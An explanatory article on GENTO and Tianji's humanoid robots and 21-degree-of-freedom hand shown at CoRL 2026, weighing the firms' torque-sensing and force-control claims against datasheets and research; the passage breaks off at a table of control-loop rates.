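# GENTO's humanoid robots and dexterous hand at CoRL 2026

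## What GENTO showed in Austin

GENTO is a Chinese brand of humanoid robots that grew out of Tianji Intelligence, a maker of robot arms in Dongguan. In the week of 9 November 2026, it exhibited for the first time at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), in Austin, Texas. Its stand, Booth 602, was open until 1 p.m. on Wednesday 11 November. GENTO brought two complete robots: Luna, a humanoid on wheels that copied visitors' movements, and Marvin Pro, a pair of arms on a fixed base that picked out objects visitors described aloud. It also brought a prototype hand with 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving).

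In a press release from Austin on 10 November, *Tianji Intelligence Debuts 21-DoF Dexterous Hand at CoRL 2026* (2026), GENTO announced that it was showing the hand in public for the first time. Luna was older. Jack (2026) had already described it in *WRC上，机器人开始折叠了*, a favourable trade article about that August's World Robot Conference. The article also described Skye, a sister model whose body moves up and down on a lift, but Skye was not on show in Austin. The hand's 21 degrees of freedom did not set a record. BrainCo, another Chinese firm, had released a hand with the same number in April, according to eHangzhou's *BrainCo releases Revo 3 dexterous hand* (2026).

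The fullest account of the stand is an article that GENTO (2026) paid for in Gizmodo, an American technology site, under the label "Partner Content With GENTO". It was published a little over nine hours before the stand closed, so it describes what the machines were there to do. It gives no count of how often they succeeded. Other sources cover the conference better than the stand. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026), for instance, confirms that the chip company NVIDIA launched its new robot model, GR00T 2, there. Information about the exhibits and their performance comes mostly from GENTO.

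### A research conference as a shop window

CoRL is an academic meeting, held every year since 2017, where researchers present papers selected by reviewers. It covers the overlap of robotics and machine learning, in which researchers train a model on examples or let it practise instead of programming a robot's movements one by one. NVIDIA's Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, mentions thousands of submissions for the 2026 meeting, six of which reached the final round for the best paper awards. According to Docca, earlier work in simulation taught robots to walk, roll and hop, and attention has now moved to manipulation, or handling objects, in tasks such as aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small components.

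A company that sells robot arms has good reasons to exhibit at CoRL. A laboratory that trains a model to handle objects needs a robot to run it on. It also wants to read the robot's sensors and command its joints directly, which many factory robots do not allow. Once a group has published a result on one arm, other groups can repeat it more easily if they buy the same arm. GENTO says Tianji's customers include laboratories at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and the University of Chicago.

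Other hardware firms used the 2026 conferences in the same way. Gasgoo's *Inspire Robots Debuts 22-DOF Fully Direct-Drive Dexterous Hand at IROS 2026* (2026) reports that Inspire Robots unveiled a hand with 22 degrees of freedom at IROS, a large robotics conference that ran in Pittsburgh from 27 September to 1 October. Tashan Technology, a Chinese maker of touch sensors, got publicity at CoRL without a new product. 程 (2026) reports in *他山科技成为英伟达最新数采设备触觉传感器服务商* that the firm announced its sensors cover the fingertips and palm of DexUMI, a wearable device for recording hand movements, which NVIDIA scientist Jim Fan presented in Austin. NVIDIA plans to publish hardware designs along with its models and datasets, and a supplier whose part appears in a published design can hope for orders from every laboratory that builds it.

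### Tianji, GENTO and Marvin

The names Tianji and GENTO are easy to mix up, partly because Tianji's name was on half the stand. The company is Tianji Intelligence (Guangdong Tianji Intelligent System Co., Ltd.). According to EqualOcean, it began as the in-house automation division of Everwin Precision, a Shenzhen manufacturer. It makes sensors, joints and arms, and sells the arms under the name Marvin. GENTO is the name on the complete humanoids, Luna and Skye, and on the new hand.

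Marvin Pro does not fit neatly into this scheme because it is a working two-armed robot that GENTO exhibited but that carries Tianji's name. NVIDIA used a version with a tailored head and body for its GR00T 2 demonstrations that week. Every GENTO humanoid has Tianji arms, but most robots with these arms come from other companies. Jack writes that many companies have chosen Marvin arms for their own machines, and Gasgoo's *Seeds* counts 45 humanoid makers and AI companies among Tianji's customers.

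GENTO's own texts differ on how separate it is from Tianji. In the press release of 10 November it is "Tianji Intelligence's embodied robotics brand", but in the Gizmodo article a day later it is "an independent humanoid robot brand incubated by Tianji Intelligence". The first description fits the other evidence better. The press release credits the hand to Tianji in its headline and to GENTO in its opening line. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 also treats the two as one business. In its report on Tianji's September funding round, *首发|蚂蚁集团、SOFINA，领投了一家广东具身智能公司* (2026), Luna and Skye appear as Tianji's products, and part of the money is to go into developing them further. GENTO may have its own staff and plans, but it is independent only in a loose sense, because its product development depends on Tianji's funding round.

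LimX Dynamics (2026), a different company, launched a humanoid also named Luna in May 2026. LimX's Luna is 160 cm tall, has 27 degrees of freedom and is meant for shopping malls, theme parks and exhibitions. GENTO's Luna is about 170 cm tall, runs on wheels and folds down to 79 cm.

### Degrees of freedom, torque, policies and teleoperation

A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move. A door has one, because it can only swing on its hinges. A human arm has seven: three at the shoulder, one at the elbow, one in the twist of the forearm and two at the wrist. Six are in principle enough to put a hand at a chosen point and angle, since three numbers fix an object's position and three more fix its orientation. The seventh is a spare, which lets a person swing an elbow while the palm stays flat on a table. Each Marvin arm also has seven, so it can move its elbow around an obstacle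 without moving whatever it holds. A higher count doesn't mean a robot is stronger or more precise, and the total depends on what the maker includes. Jack gives Luna 26 degrees of freedom without counting the hands.

Torque is turning force, the thing a hand applies to a wrench. For a force at right angles to the lever, it equals the force times the distance from the axis:

τ = F × r

Torque is measured in newton-metres (N·m), with force in newtons and distance in metres. A one-kilogram bag of sugar weighs about 9.8 newtons. Held at arm's length, 0.6 metres from the shoulder, it puts a torque of about 5.9 N·m on the shoulder. At 0.2 metres, the torque drops to about 2 N·m, which is why people carry heavy things close to the body.

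The same formula explains how a sensor in a robot's shoulder can register a touch on its hand. A push of one newton at 0.6 metres adds 0.6 N·m at the shoulder. A push of three newtons at 0.2 metres adds the same amount, so the controller has to compare readings from several joints to distinguish a light touch on the hand from a firmer one near the elbow.

In robot learning, a policy is a trained model that repeatedly turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Unlike a program that follows fixed steps, it can keep correcting the robot's movements as conditions change. A policy typically takes in camera images, joint angles and an instruction in words, and outputs a short series of movements. GR00T 2 is a world action model, a recent kind of policy that predicts future video along with the robot's actions.

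Visitors to the stand could try teleoperating Luna, which means controlling the robot by making movements that it copies. Research laboratories use teleoperation mainly to produce training data. While a person guides the robot through a task, a computer records the images, joint readings and commands, and the policy then learns to give similar commands in similar situations. This takes a lot of human time; NVIDIA used about 23,500 hours of teleoperation to train GR00T 2, according to 易 (2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*. Luna comes with software for both guiding the robot and recording the data.

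### The case for measuring force

GENTO begins the case for its technology with tasks people do by hand. Assembling parts, inserting one thing into another, turning a screwdriver and wiping a surface all involve continuous contact. According to GENTO, a robot without force sensing can still follow a preplanned path, but it cannot adapt if a part resists, the surface moves or the object is slightly out of place.

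Suppose a robot is wiping a table that is two millimetres higher than its program assumes, and its arm holds the planned path with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, or 50 newtons for every millimetre off the path. (These numbers are illustrative and describe no particular robot.) The cloth then presses down with 100 newtons, about the weight of ten kilograms. If the table is two millimetres too low, the cloth never touches it. An arm that behaves like a soft spring of 500 newtons per metre and aims two centimetres below the surface presses with 10 newtons. An error of two millimetres in either direction changes that force by one newton, so the arm still wipes the table.

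A stiff robot that knows only positions does have trouble with contact, but "cannot adapt" is too strong. A robot can correct its aim with a camera, use one force sensor at the wrist instead of a torque sensor in every joint, or estimate the load from the current its motors draw. Factories have long used springy mounts that let a peg slide into a hole without any sensing. The case for torque sensors in the joints depends on how much better they work than these cheaper methods, and at which tasks. NVIDIA is interested in the same delicate work, but Docca emphasizes rehearsing it in simulation.

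GENTO's sales argument also covers training data. A robot that does not measure force cannot record it, and GENTO concludes that the robot's training data lacks the signals that describe contact. The first claim is true by definition, but it is much less certain that a policy needs those signals. According to 易's figures, video of people at work makes up more than nine-tenths of the hours in GR00T 2's training data, and video contains no force readings. A policy might still do better with force readings, particularly where the hand hides the point of contact from the camera, but it would take experiments to show this.

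### From the sensor to the robot

According to 智东西, Tianji worked upwards from the components, while many robot makers start with the complete machine and buy the parts. GENTO describes the result as a five-level stack, with torque sensing at the bottom and the hand at the top.

When a robot sets a cup down on a table, the table pushes back on the cup. Because this force acts at a distance from the arm's joints, it changes the torque in most of them. Each joint contains a MEMS (micro-electromechanical systems) torque sensor, a tiny mechanical structure made with chip-making methods. The sensor is part of a joint module, a single unit that also holds the motor, its driver, a gear reducer, a brake and an encoder, which measures the joint's angle. A controller compares the measured torque with the target torque and adjusts the motor so that the arm eases off instead of driving the cup into the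 table.

The arm has seven joints. The hand has 21 degrees of freedom, which it needs to hold the cup and then release it without tipping it over. Luna adds a second arm and hand, a folding body, a wheeled base and a computer. The policy runs on top of these parts. It determines that the cup should go on the table and depends on the lower levels to carry out the movement.

Hardware faults can also end up in the training data. Jack points out that temperature affects sensors and that play in the joints can make one command produce different movements. If a torque sensor drifts as the robot warms up, the arm presses harder or softer than commanded. Anyone who records training data on that arm also records the drift, and may find it hard to tell later whether the task or the robot changed.

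## How a joint measures torque

Torque is hard to measure directly, so engineers let it bend a piece of metal and measure the bend. This piece, called the flexure, sits between the joint's gears and the next link of the arm, so all the torque the joint delivers passes through it.

In many robot joints the flexure looks like a small wheel. The gears drive the hub, the next link bolts onto the rim, and the spokes bend slightly under load. Kim, Ham and Kim (2026), in *Compact Optical Single-axis Joint Torque Sensor*, describe a wheel with four spokes that they built at KAIST, a South Korean university. The torque T and the force F on each spoke are related by

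T = 4 × F × r

where r is the distance from the axis at which the force acts. In their sensor r is 19 millimetres, so a torque of 20 N·m puts about 263 newtons on each spoke.

The spokes have to be stiff, or the arm would wobble. TE Connectivity's *Cobot 扭矩传感器* (2024), a datasheet for a sensor that fits the joints of cobots (robot arms that work beside people), lists a stiffness above 100,000 N·m per radian. GENTO says Tianji's joints detect torques down to 0.02 N·m. That torque would twist a flexure as stiff as TE Connectivity's by 0.2 millionths of a radian. Three centimetres from the axis, the metal would move six nanometres, about the width of two dozen atoms.

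### From bent metal to newton-metres

The usual way to measure such a small movement is with strain gauges, thin conductors that engineers bond to the spokes. Strain, ε, is the change in a material's length divided by its original length. When a spoke bends, one face stretches and the other shrinks, and the gauges stretch or shrink with them. A conductor's resistance depends on its length L, its cross-section A and its resistivity ρ, a property of the material:

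R = ρL / A

Stretching makes the gauge longer and thinner, and both changes raise the resistance. For small strains,

ΔR/R = (1 + 2ν)ε + Δρ/ρ = kε

Here ν is Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material thins as it stretches, and k is the gauge factor, the gauge's sensitivity. In most metals ν is about 0.3, which makes the first part of the sum about 1.6ε. A small change in resistivity brings k to about 2. At a strain of one part in a thousand, the resistance of a 350-ohm gauge changes by only 0.7 ohms.

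A Wheatstone bridge turns that change into a voltage. It consists of four gauges in a square, with a supply voltage across one pair of opposite corners and a voltmeter across the other pair. Two gauges sit where the metal stretches and two where it shrinks, so the voltage rises at one of the voltmeter's corners and falls at the other:

V_out = V_in × [(R + ΔR)/2R − (R − ΔR)/2R] = V_in × kε

The output is zero with no load, so the electronics can amplify it strongly. If warming raises all four resistances in the same proportion, its effects cancel out. *Mechatronic design of the LWR III*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a full bridge of this kind in each joint of a seven-jointed arm that DLR developed.

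Suppose a torque sensor has a range of 100 N·m, 0.1% strain at full load and a 5-volt supply. With metal gauges, its output at full load is 10 millivolts. A torque of 0.02 N·m is 1/5,000 of the range, so it adds 2 microvolts to the output.

To convert volts into newton-metres, engineers hang known weights from a lever that they bolt to the sensor. One kilogram half a metre from the axis gives 4.9 N·m. If the sensor were perfect, two measurements would fix the whole scale:

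τ = a × (V − V₀)

where V₀ is the output with no load and a is the number of newton-metres per volt. Real sensors depart from the straight line. They also show hysteresis, which means that the output at 10 N·m depends on whether the load has just risen or fallen, and they respond a little to forces that try to tip the joint sideways.

Kim and colleagues measured the bend with eight infrared light sensors instead of strain gauges, but they faced the same problem. They loaded and unloaded the sensor five times in each direction, up to about 25 N·m, and fitted a formula with 25 coefficients to the results. By choosing coefficients that also kept the output steady at rest, they reduced the smallest torque they could detect above the noise from 0.048 to 0.022 N·m without changing the hardware.

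### What a silicon gauge changes

A MEMS gauge replaces the metal foil with a sliver of silicon etched from a wafer, like a computer chip. Stretching silicon changes its resistivity much more than its shape, because strain makes it easier or harder for electrons to move through the crystal. This piezoresistive effect makes Δρ/ρ by far the larger part of the sum, and gauge factors of around 100 are common.

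With k = 100, the example sensor's two millionths of a volt become 100 millionths. A designer can use some of that gain to make the flexure stiffer. If the spokes bend only a fifth as much, the signal is still ten times that of the metal gauges and the joint has less give.

GENTO does not describe how Tianji's sensor works inside. TE Connectivity (2020), in *使用扭矩传感器提高协作机器人的安全性能*, describes how its own MEMS sensor works. Piezoresistive gauges in a Wheatstone bridge sit on a one-piece flexure. A chip on a small circuit board corrects, amplifies and digitizes the signal, then sends it over a data line. The sensor has two such channels so that the electronics can detect a fault.

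Silicon gauges are also small, and one wafer yields many of them. Kim and colleagues note that workers usually bond conventional strain gauges by hand, which makes mass production difficult. Silicon gauges still have to be fixed to metal, so making them in a chip factory solves only part of this problem.

The drawback of silicon is that its resistance can change by about 0.1% per degree Celsius, and its gauge factor also changes with temperature. The bridge cancels the resistance change only when all four gauges are at the same temperature. In the example sensor with silicon gauges and the stiffer flexure, a gauge 0.016 °C warmer than the other three produces the same output as a torque of 0.02 N·m. TE Connectivity corrects its sensor for temperatures from 0 to 85 °C.

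Kim and colleagues' optical sensor drifted as well. They tested it in a temperature chamber at seven settings from −10 to 50 °C and fitted a correction curve. In an hour at room temperature with a steady 10 N·m load, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.033 to 0.022 N·m. They also found that one degree of warming shifted the reading by about 0.011 N·m. At that rate, 20 degrees would shift it by more than 0.2 N·m. A joint's torque sensor sits right beside a motor, which can warm it.

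### Cheaper ways to estimate torque

Every electric motor is already a rough torque meter, because its torque is nearly proportional to the current it draws. For a joint turning at a steady speed,

τ = N × k_t × i − τ_f

where N is the gear ratio, k_t is the motor's torque per ampere, i is the current and τ_f is friction. The current sensor is already in the motor driver, so this method adds almost nothing to the cost. Kim and colleagues write that many commercial cobots use it.

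Friction makes torque estimates based on motor current inaccurate. For example, a motor that produces 0.1 N·m per ampere should deliver 10 N·m with a gear ratio of 100 and a current of one ampere. If the gears have 3 N·m of friction, only 7 N·m reaches the arm when the joint is lifting a load. When the load is pushing the joint backwards, friction helps to hold it, and the torque on the arm is 13 N·m. When the joint is still, as it often is when a robot presses on something, the true torque can be anywhere between these two values.

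Kim and colleagues measured this effect on a geared motor with a maximum torque of 18 N·m, using a lever pressed against a load cell to measure the output torque. The motor did not move until the command reached about 0.13 N·m. When they relied on the motor's current and commanded 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 N·m, the motor delivered on average about 30%, 40% and 65% of those amounts. With feedback from the torque sensor, the typical error was under 0.003 N·m at all three levels.

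The sensor also helped at higher torques. When the command rose and fell slowly with an amplitude of 10 N·m, the typical error was 1.2 N·m with current alone and 0.15 N·m with the sensor. This comparison favors the sensor because the current-only test used the motor's torque command without correcting for friction. A controller with a good model of the gears can subtract much of the friction while the joint is moving, though it has less information when the joint stops. Some robot makers keep friction low by using large motors with very little gearing, but this adds weight.

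Another approach puts a real spring between the gears and the link. Encoders measure the angle on both sides, and the difference gives the torque:

τ = K × (θ₁ − θ₂)

where K is the spring's stiffness. HEBI, for example, sells actuators that hold a motor, gears, a spring, encoders and electronics in one package. A torque sensor's flexure is a spring as well, only a far stiffer one. With a spring of 200 N·m per radian, a torque of 0.02 N·m produces a twist 500 times larger than in TE Connectivity's flexure, and ordinary encoders come much closer to detecting it. But a load of 10 N·m makes the end of a 0.6-metre arm sag by three centimetres, against 0.06 millimetres with the stiff flexure. The motor can correct the sag, but only after a delay, and the arm tends to swing on its springs when it moves fast.

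The third alternative is a single sensor at the wrist that measures force along three axes and torque about three axes. It sits close to the tool, beyond all the gears and most of the arm's weight, so it suits jobs such as pushing a peg into a hole. It can't detect a person leaning on the elbow, whereas DLR used the joint sensors in its arm to detect collisions anywhere along the structure, damp vibrations and adjust how softly the arm responded. According to Kim and colleagues, a wrist sensor also can't measure how much torque each joint loses to friction.

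The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (2026) reports in *当力传感器从高配变标配，资本涌向机器人产业上游“卖铲人”* that Blue Point Touch (蓝点触控) sells humanoid makers both six-axis force sensors and joint torque sensors. Its six-axis sensors held more than 70% of China's humanoid market in the first three quarters of 2025. Seven joint torque sensors per arm are hard to justify for a maker that only wants good force readings at the hand. They make more sense in an arm that has to respond to contact along its whole length and control each joint's torque despite friction, which is how Tianji presents its arms.

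### The joint module

Tianji's sensors go into joint modules. In each module, the motor turns fast with little torque, the gear reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque, and the brake holds the arm up if the power fails. Combining these parts with the driver and encoder in one housing reduces the number of cables, brackets and bearings. GENTO says this makes the module roughly 25% lighter than comparable designs.

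Integrating a joint's drive, sensors and electronics into one unit is well established. DLR's joint units contained a motor, a brake, a 160:1 or 100:1 gear, a torque sensor, two position sensors and the electronics. *Robot components*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, describes similar units that also measure temperature and acceleration.

The 25% may be correct, but GENTO names neither the comparable designs nor the torque at which it compared them. *Robotics Drives Products and Services* (2024), a catalogue from the Swiss motor maker maxon, lists joints that weigh from 0.9 to 5.3 kg and deliver peak torques from 12 to 484 N·m, with the brake and torque sensor as optional extras. A module without them could easily weigh a quarter less than a rival that includes both. GENTO's parts list includes a brake but no torque sensor, so it is unclear whether the sensor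 counts towards the weight.

### Resolution and accuracy

GENTO reports torque detection down to 0.02 N·m and "absolute force control accuracy within 0.3 N·m". The first figure is a resolution, the smallest change that shows up in the reading, and the second is an accuracy, the largest gap between the intended torque and the true one. A kitchen scale that displays single grams but always reads 15 grams too high has a resolution of one gram and an accuracy of 15 grams.

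Dividing a torque by its distance from the joint turns it into a force. At 0.6 metres,

0.02 N·m ÷ 0.6 m ≈ 0.03 N

0.3 N·m ÷ 0.6 m = 0.5 N

So the joint could detect a change in load of about 3.4 grams at the hand, but when it presses with a set force, that force may be off by the weight of about 50 grams. That is accurate enough for wiping a table and for most assembly work. If the same 0.3 N·m applies to a wrist joint, ten centimetres from the fingertips, the error there grows to three newtons, the weight of about 300 grams. GENTO gives only one figure and does not specify which joint it applies to.

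The arm's own weight makes the finer figure hard to use. A 3 kg link with its centre of mass 0.3 metres from the shoulder loads the joint with 8.8 N·m when the arm is level. The controller has to subtract this load to detect a touch, and a 1% error in the link's mass puts the result off by 0.09 N·m. An arm can therefore detect a sudden light touch, which changes the reading abruptly, much more easily than it can measure a light, steady push.

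Resolution also depends on how long the electronics average the signal. Kim and colleagues report a resolution of 0.0224 N·m, which is three times the standard deviation of the noise, at 1,000 unfiltered readings a second. If the noise is random, averaging 100 readings makes this figure ten times smaller but slows the response. GENTO does not give a sampling rate, filter or measuring range for its 0.02 N·m figure.

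### The "industry norm" of 1–5 N·m

GENTO compares the 0.02 N·m with "an industry norm of 1–5 N·m", which would make Tianji's joints 50 to 250 times as sensitive as usual. GENTO gives no source for this norm, which is hard to reconcile with the datasheets of other arms that measure torque.

Franka Emika's *Panda Datasheet* (2019) describes an arm with a torque sensor in each of its seven joints. It lists a torque resolution below 0.02 N·m, the same figure Tianji gives seven years later. That figure appears to apply to the hand, where software calculates torque from the joint readings. The sensors themselves seem to be about as fine. Duke University's *Robot hand* lists their resolution as 13 bits, or 8,192 steps, and Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) gives a limit of ±87 N·m for the four largest joints of the Panda's successor. If the 8,192 steps cover that range, each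 step is 0.021 N·m. The newer datasheet lists no resolution or accuracy for the torque sensors in the Research 3, the current model.

The German robot maker KUKA states an accuracy of ±2% of each axis's maximum torque for its LBR iiwa arm. The iiwa's torque sensing grew out of DLR's work. The sensors in DLR's arm had ranges of 165, 70 and 30 N·m, so 2% errors would be 3.3, 1.4 and 0.6 N·m. KUKA's limits differ from DLR's, but errors of this size fall mostly within the 1–5 N·m that GENTO gives as the norm. GENTO most likely compared Tianji's resolution with other arms' accuracy. It may also have had in mind cobots that estimate torque from motor current, where gear friction can hide several newton-metres. In that case the norm describes arms without torque sensors, and the comparison leaves out Tianji's closest rivals.

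| Source | Device | Resolution | Accuracy or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENTO | Tianji's arms | 0.02 N·m | 0.3 N·m, for controlled torque |
| Franka Emika | Panda, apparently at the hand | under 0.02 N·m | 0.15 N·m, relative |
| KUKA | LBR iiwa, each axis | – | ±2% of maximum torque |
| TE Connectivity | Sensor for cobot joints | 0.025% of range | ±0.25% of range each for non-linearity and hysteresis |
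| Kim and colleagues | Optical sensor, 80 N·m range | 0.022 N·m | 0.027 N·m, typical error |

A large gap between resolution and accuracy is normal. The commercial sensor that Kim and colleagues used as their main reference has a resolution of 0.009 N·m, but its stated accuracy is 1% of an 80 N·m range, or 0.8 N·m. For a 100 N·m range, TE Connectivity's percentages would mean a resolution of 0.025 N·m and errors of up to 0.25 N·m each from non-linearity and hysteresis. Tianji's two figures are very close to these and are credible for a good modern torque sensor. The 0.3 N·m figure is the more impressive one because it covers the controlled joint as well as its sensor.

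Outside tests of the other arms show why datasheet figures need checking. In *On the Interaction Force Sensing Accuracy Of Franka Emika Panda Robot*, Budau Petrea, Bertoni and Oboe (2021) checked the Panda's force estimates against a load cell. They found the estimates fairly good, but only after recording the arm moving without contact and subtracting disturbances such as friction. *Toward Torque Control of a KUKA LBR IIWA for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), for which Disney Research fixed a separate force sensor to the end of an LBR iiwa, reports a non-linearity in the arm's torque sensing. GENTO cites no comparable test of a Marvin arm.

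### The claim to be first

Gasgoo's *Tianji Robot completes 1 billion yuan round funding* describes Tianji as the world's first "embodied intelligence" company to put MEMS torque sensors of its own design into a robot's joints. Embodied intelligence is the Chinese industry's usual term for AI that acts through a body. Other organizations had already met most of the conditions in this claim separately. DLR built torque sensors into every joint of its own arm, using conventional strain gauges. TE Connectivity was describing MEMS-based sensors for cobot joints by 2020, but as a supplier. Another TE Connectivity paper describes its work with a large, unnamed robot company on that company's next cobot.

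Tianji is therefore first only in a narrow sense, as a company in this young category that designs both the MEMS sensor and the arm around it. GENTO dates the start of the sensor work to 2015, when the future company was still Everwin's automation division, but that date does not show when the first sensor went into a working joint. A patent filing or a dated delivery would be better evidence, and Gasgoo's article contains neither.

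Making the sensor in-house could matter more for cost than for who did it first. Kim and colleagues describe joint torque sensors as typically expensive and too bulky, which has kept them out of many robots. A two-armed robot with seven joints in each arm needs 14 of them. If Tianji can make them cheaply and keep them consistent across joints, it has an advantage over firms that buy theirs. GENTO has not given a price for the sensor.

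## How a robot regulates how hard it pushes

Good torque readings only help if a controller responds to them correctly. Suppose a robot must push a plug into a socket that sits 2 mm to the left of where its program expects it. The socket has a bevelled rim, so the plug will slide in if the arm yields 2 mm sideways.

When the rim pushes the plug 2 mm to the left, a position controller raises the motors' torque to push it back. Many position controllers also add up the error over time, so the sideways force keeps growing until the plug bends, the socket shifts or a safety limit stops the robot. Under impedance control, the arm behaves like a spring and damper, so the force depends on the size of the error and doesn't build up over time. The plug slides in at the soft setting from the table-wiping example, a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre.

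Factories can't eliminate errors of this kind. Flexiv's (2026) brochure for its force-controlled arms, *自适应机器人产品手册*, lists several causes: differences between parts, bending under load, small errors that build up over several assembly steps, and systematic errors in computer vision. Flexiv markets force control as the remedy and says its robots work mainly by feel, with vision in support.

In an experiment at EPFL, a Swiss university, a robot lifted objects more often and had fewer safety stops when its gripper was compliant, meaning that it gave slightly under force. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, trained a policy in simulation to pick up and lift objects, then ran it on a real robot with the table raised by 6 mm. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and had a safety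 stop in 53.3%. With a compliant gripper and the same policy, lifts rose to 63.3% and safety stops fell to 16.7%. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of thirtieths, which suggests 30 attempts with each gripper, or a multiple of 30.

The give in Hughes's experiment came from the gripper's mechanical structure, not a controller. A mechanical spring responds without delay, but its stiffness is fixed during a task. Impedance control sets stiffness as a number in software, so it can change mid-task.

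### The impedance law

Neville Hogan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the method in 1985 in a three-part paper, *Impedance Control: An Approach to Manipulation*. He started from the fact that a robot touching an object can't choose its position and its force separately. When a hand presses on a table, the table's stiffness determines how much force the hand exerts at each position. Hogan proposed that the controller instead set the relation between the hand's motion and its force. This relation is called impedance, a term from electrical engineering, where it relates voltage to current.

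In its simplest form the law is

F = K(x_d − x) + D(v_d − v)

F is the force the hand should apply, in newtons. The desired and actual positions are x_d and x, in metres, and the desired and actual velocities are v_d and v, in metres per second. K is the stiffness in newtons per metre, and D is the damping in newton-seconds per metre. The first term acts as a spring that pulls the hand towards x_d, and the second acts as a shock absorber that keeps the hand from swinging back and forth. Hogan's general version also sets how heavy the hand feels when pushed.

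If K = 500, D = 80, and the hand is one centimetre short of a fixed target and approaching it at 0.05 m/s, the spring pulls the hand toward the target with 5 newtons and the damper resists with 4. The net force is 1 newton, so the hand arrives slowly.

In three dimensions, K and D become matrices, so a programmer can choose a different stiffness for each direction. To insert the plug, the arm can be stiff along the socket's axis and soft sideways.

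GENTO says the Cartesian stiffness of Tianji's arms reaches 15,000 N/m. Cartesian stiffness applies to the hand's movement along straight axes, not to the turning of a single joint. At 15,000 N/m, an error of 1 mm produces a force of 15 newtons, and 10 mm produces 150 newtons, the weight of about 15 kg. At 500 N/m, the same errors produce 0.5 and 5 newtons. An arm at maximum stiffness would push the misplaced plug sideways with 30 newtons.

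These figures assume that the surface doesn't move. If it gives a little, the hand ends up closer to its target and the force falls. When the target lies 1 mm below a surface with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, the stiff arm presses with

F = 0.001 × (15,000 × 50,000) ÷ (15,000 + 50,000) ≈ 11.5 N

For the soft arm the answer is still almost exactly 0.5 newtons, so its force is about the same on wood as on steel.

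GENTO describes the result as a robot that can "regulate exactly how hard it pushes". Impedance control can't do that by itself, because the force also depends on where the surface is. If an arm with a stiffness of 15,000 N/m aims to press with 10 newtons, but a rigid surface is 2 mm higher than expected, it presses with 40 newtons. Holding an exact force requires direct force control, in which the controller compares the measured force with the desired one and keeps correcting the difference. Many robots combine the two methods.

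### Turning a force at the hand into torques

Motors turn joints, so the controller has to convert F into a torque for each joint. It does this with the Jacobian, J, a table of numbers that relates the speed of each joint to the velocity of the hand. If ω stands for the joint speeds,

v = Jω

If nothing is lost to friction, the power the joints put in (torque times joint speed) equals the power that comes out at the hand (force times velocity). For this to hold at every speed, the torques must be

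τ = JᵀF

where Jᵀ is the transposed Jacobian, the same table with its rows and columns swapped.

A simple arm shows how this works. Its upper arm and forearm are each 0.3 metres long and move in a vertical plane. The upper arm hangs straight down and the forearm points straight ahead. Turning the shoulder moves the hand forwards and upwards equally, and turning the elbow moves it only upwards:

v_forward = 0.3 ω_shoulder

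v_up = 0.3 ω_shoulder + 0.3 ω_elbow

Swapping rows and columns gives the torques:

τ_shoulder = 0.3 F_forward + 0.3 F_up

τ_elbow = 0.3 F_up

To push forwards with 10 newtons, the arm needs 3 N·m from the shoulder and none from the elbow, because the line of the force runs through the elbow. To press down with 10 newtons, it needs 3 N·m from each joint in the downward direction.

The arm also has to carry its own weight, so the controller adds gravity compensation:

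τ = JᵀF + g(q)

Here q stands for the joint angles and g(q) for the torques that hold the arm up in that pose. If the forearm weighs 1.5 kg and its centre of mass is halfway along, holding it up takes an upward torque of 2.2 N·m at each joint. The upper arm hangs vertically and needs no torque. For the downward push, the elbow motor needs to supply only 0.8 N·m, because the forearm's weight supplies the rest. For fast movements, the equation also needs terms for the inertia of the links.

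The same formula works for a seven-joint arm such as a Marvin, but the extra joint needs its own rule. For example, the controller can act like a weak spring that pulls the elbow towards a suitable height.

Some robots skip the Jacobian and put a spring and damper in each joint instead. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, lists torque, angle, angular velocity, stiffness and damping as the motor commands for its Z1 arm. These five numbers fit a joint-level version of the same law:

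τ = k(q_d − q) + d(ω_d − ω) + τ_extra

This is quick to compute, but the stiffness at the hand changes with the arm's pose. A joint stiffness of 180 N·m per radian gives 500 N/m at the hand when it is 0.6 metres from the joint, and 2,000 N/m when the arm folds to bring it within 0.3 metres.

### Loops inside loops

The impedance law only calculates a torque. To deliver it, the joint needs a control loop, which repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and makes a correction. Bolignari, Rizzello and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight Human-Friendly Robotic Arm Based on Transparent Hydrostatic Transmissions*, used two nested loops on a two-link arm driven from a distance by fluid. The inner loop regulated the torque at each joint with a high bandwidth, and the outer loop produced different springy responses to a person's touch.

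The inner loop has to run several times faster than the outer one, so that the outer loop can treat each torque it commands as already delivered. If the two run at similar speeds, the outer loop responds to torques that the inner loop is still correcting, and the arm can start to oscillate.

A trained policy can add another layer on top of an impedance controller. *FILIC* (Ge, Jia and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a two-loop structure and contrasts this with policies that work mainly with positions. A policy that updates its plan a few times a second is much too slow to manage a collision, but the impedance controller can respond between updates.

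DLR's engineers showed how to control torque through flexible gears by feeding back four signals from each joint of their robot arms: the motor's angle, its speed, the torque and the torque's rate of change. The torque signal also made the motor seem lighter. Behind a 100:1 gear, a motor's rotor resists a push on the arm with 10,000 times its own inertia. A small rotor of 0.00005 kg·m² then feels like 0.5 kg·m², equivalent to an extra 1.4 kg on a hand 0.6 metres from the joint. When the sensor detects a push, the torque loop drives the motor in the same direction, which cancels part of this added inertia.

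GENTO advertises "four-loop closed-loop compliant impedance control", and Gasgoo says the M6S Lite has built-in four-loop control. Neither names the four loops. They are most likely current, torque, speed and position, since an ordinary industrial motor drive already has loops for current, speed and position, and a joint torque sensor makes a torque loop possible. Tianji could also be counting current, joint torque, joint impedance and impedance at the hand. The number of loops is a poor guide to quality, because a badly tuned loop makes an arm worse.

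### The 8 kHz, 1 kHz and 160 Hz figures

Tianji's arms come with three rates that all appear in hertz but describe different things.

| Figure | Meaning | Arm | Corresponding time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
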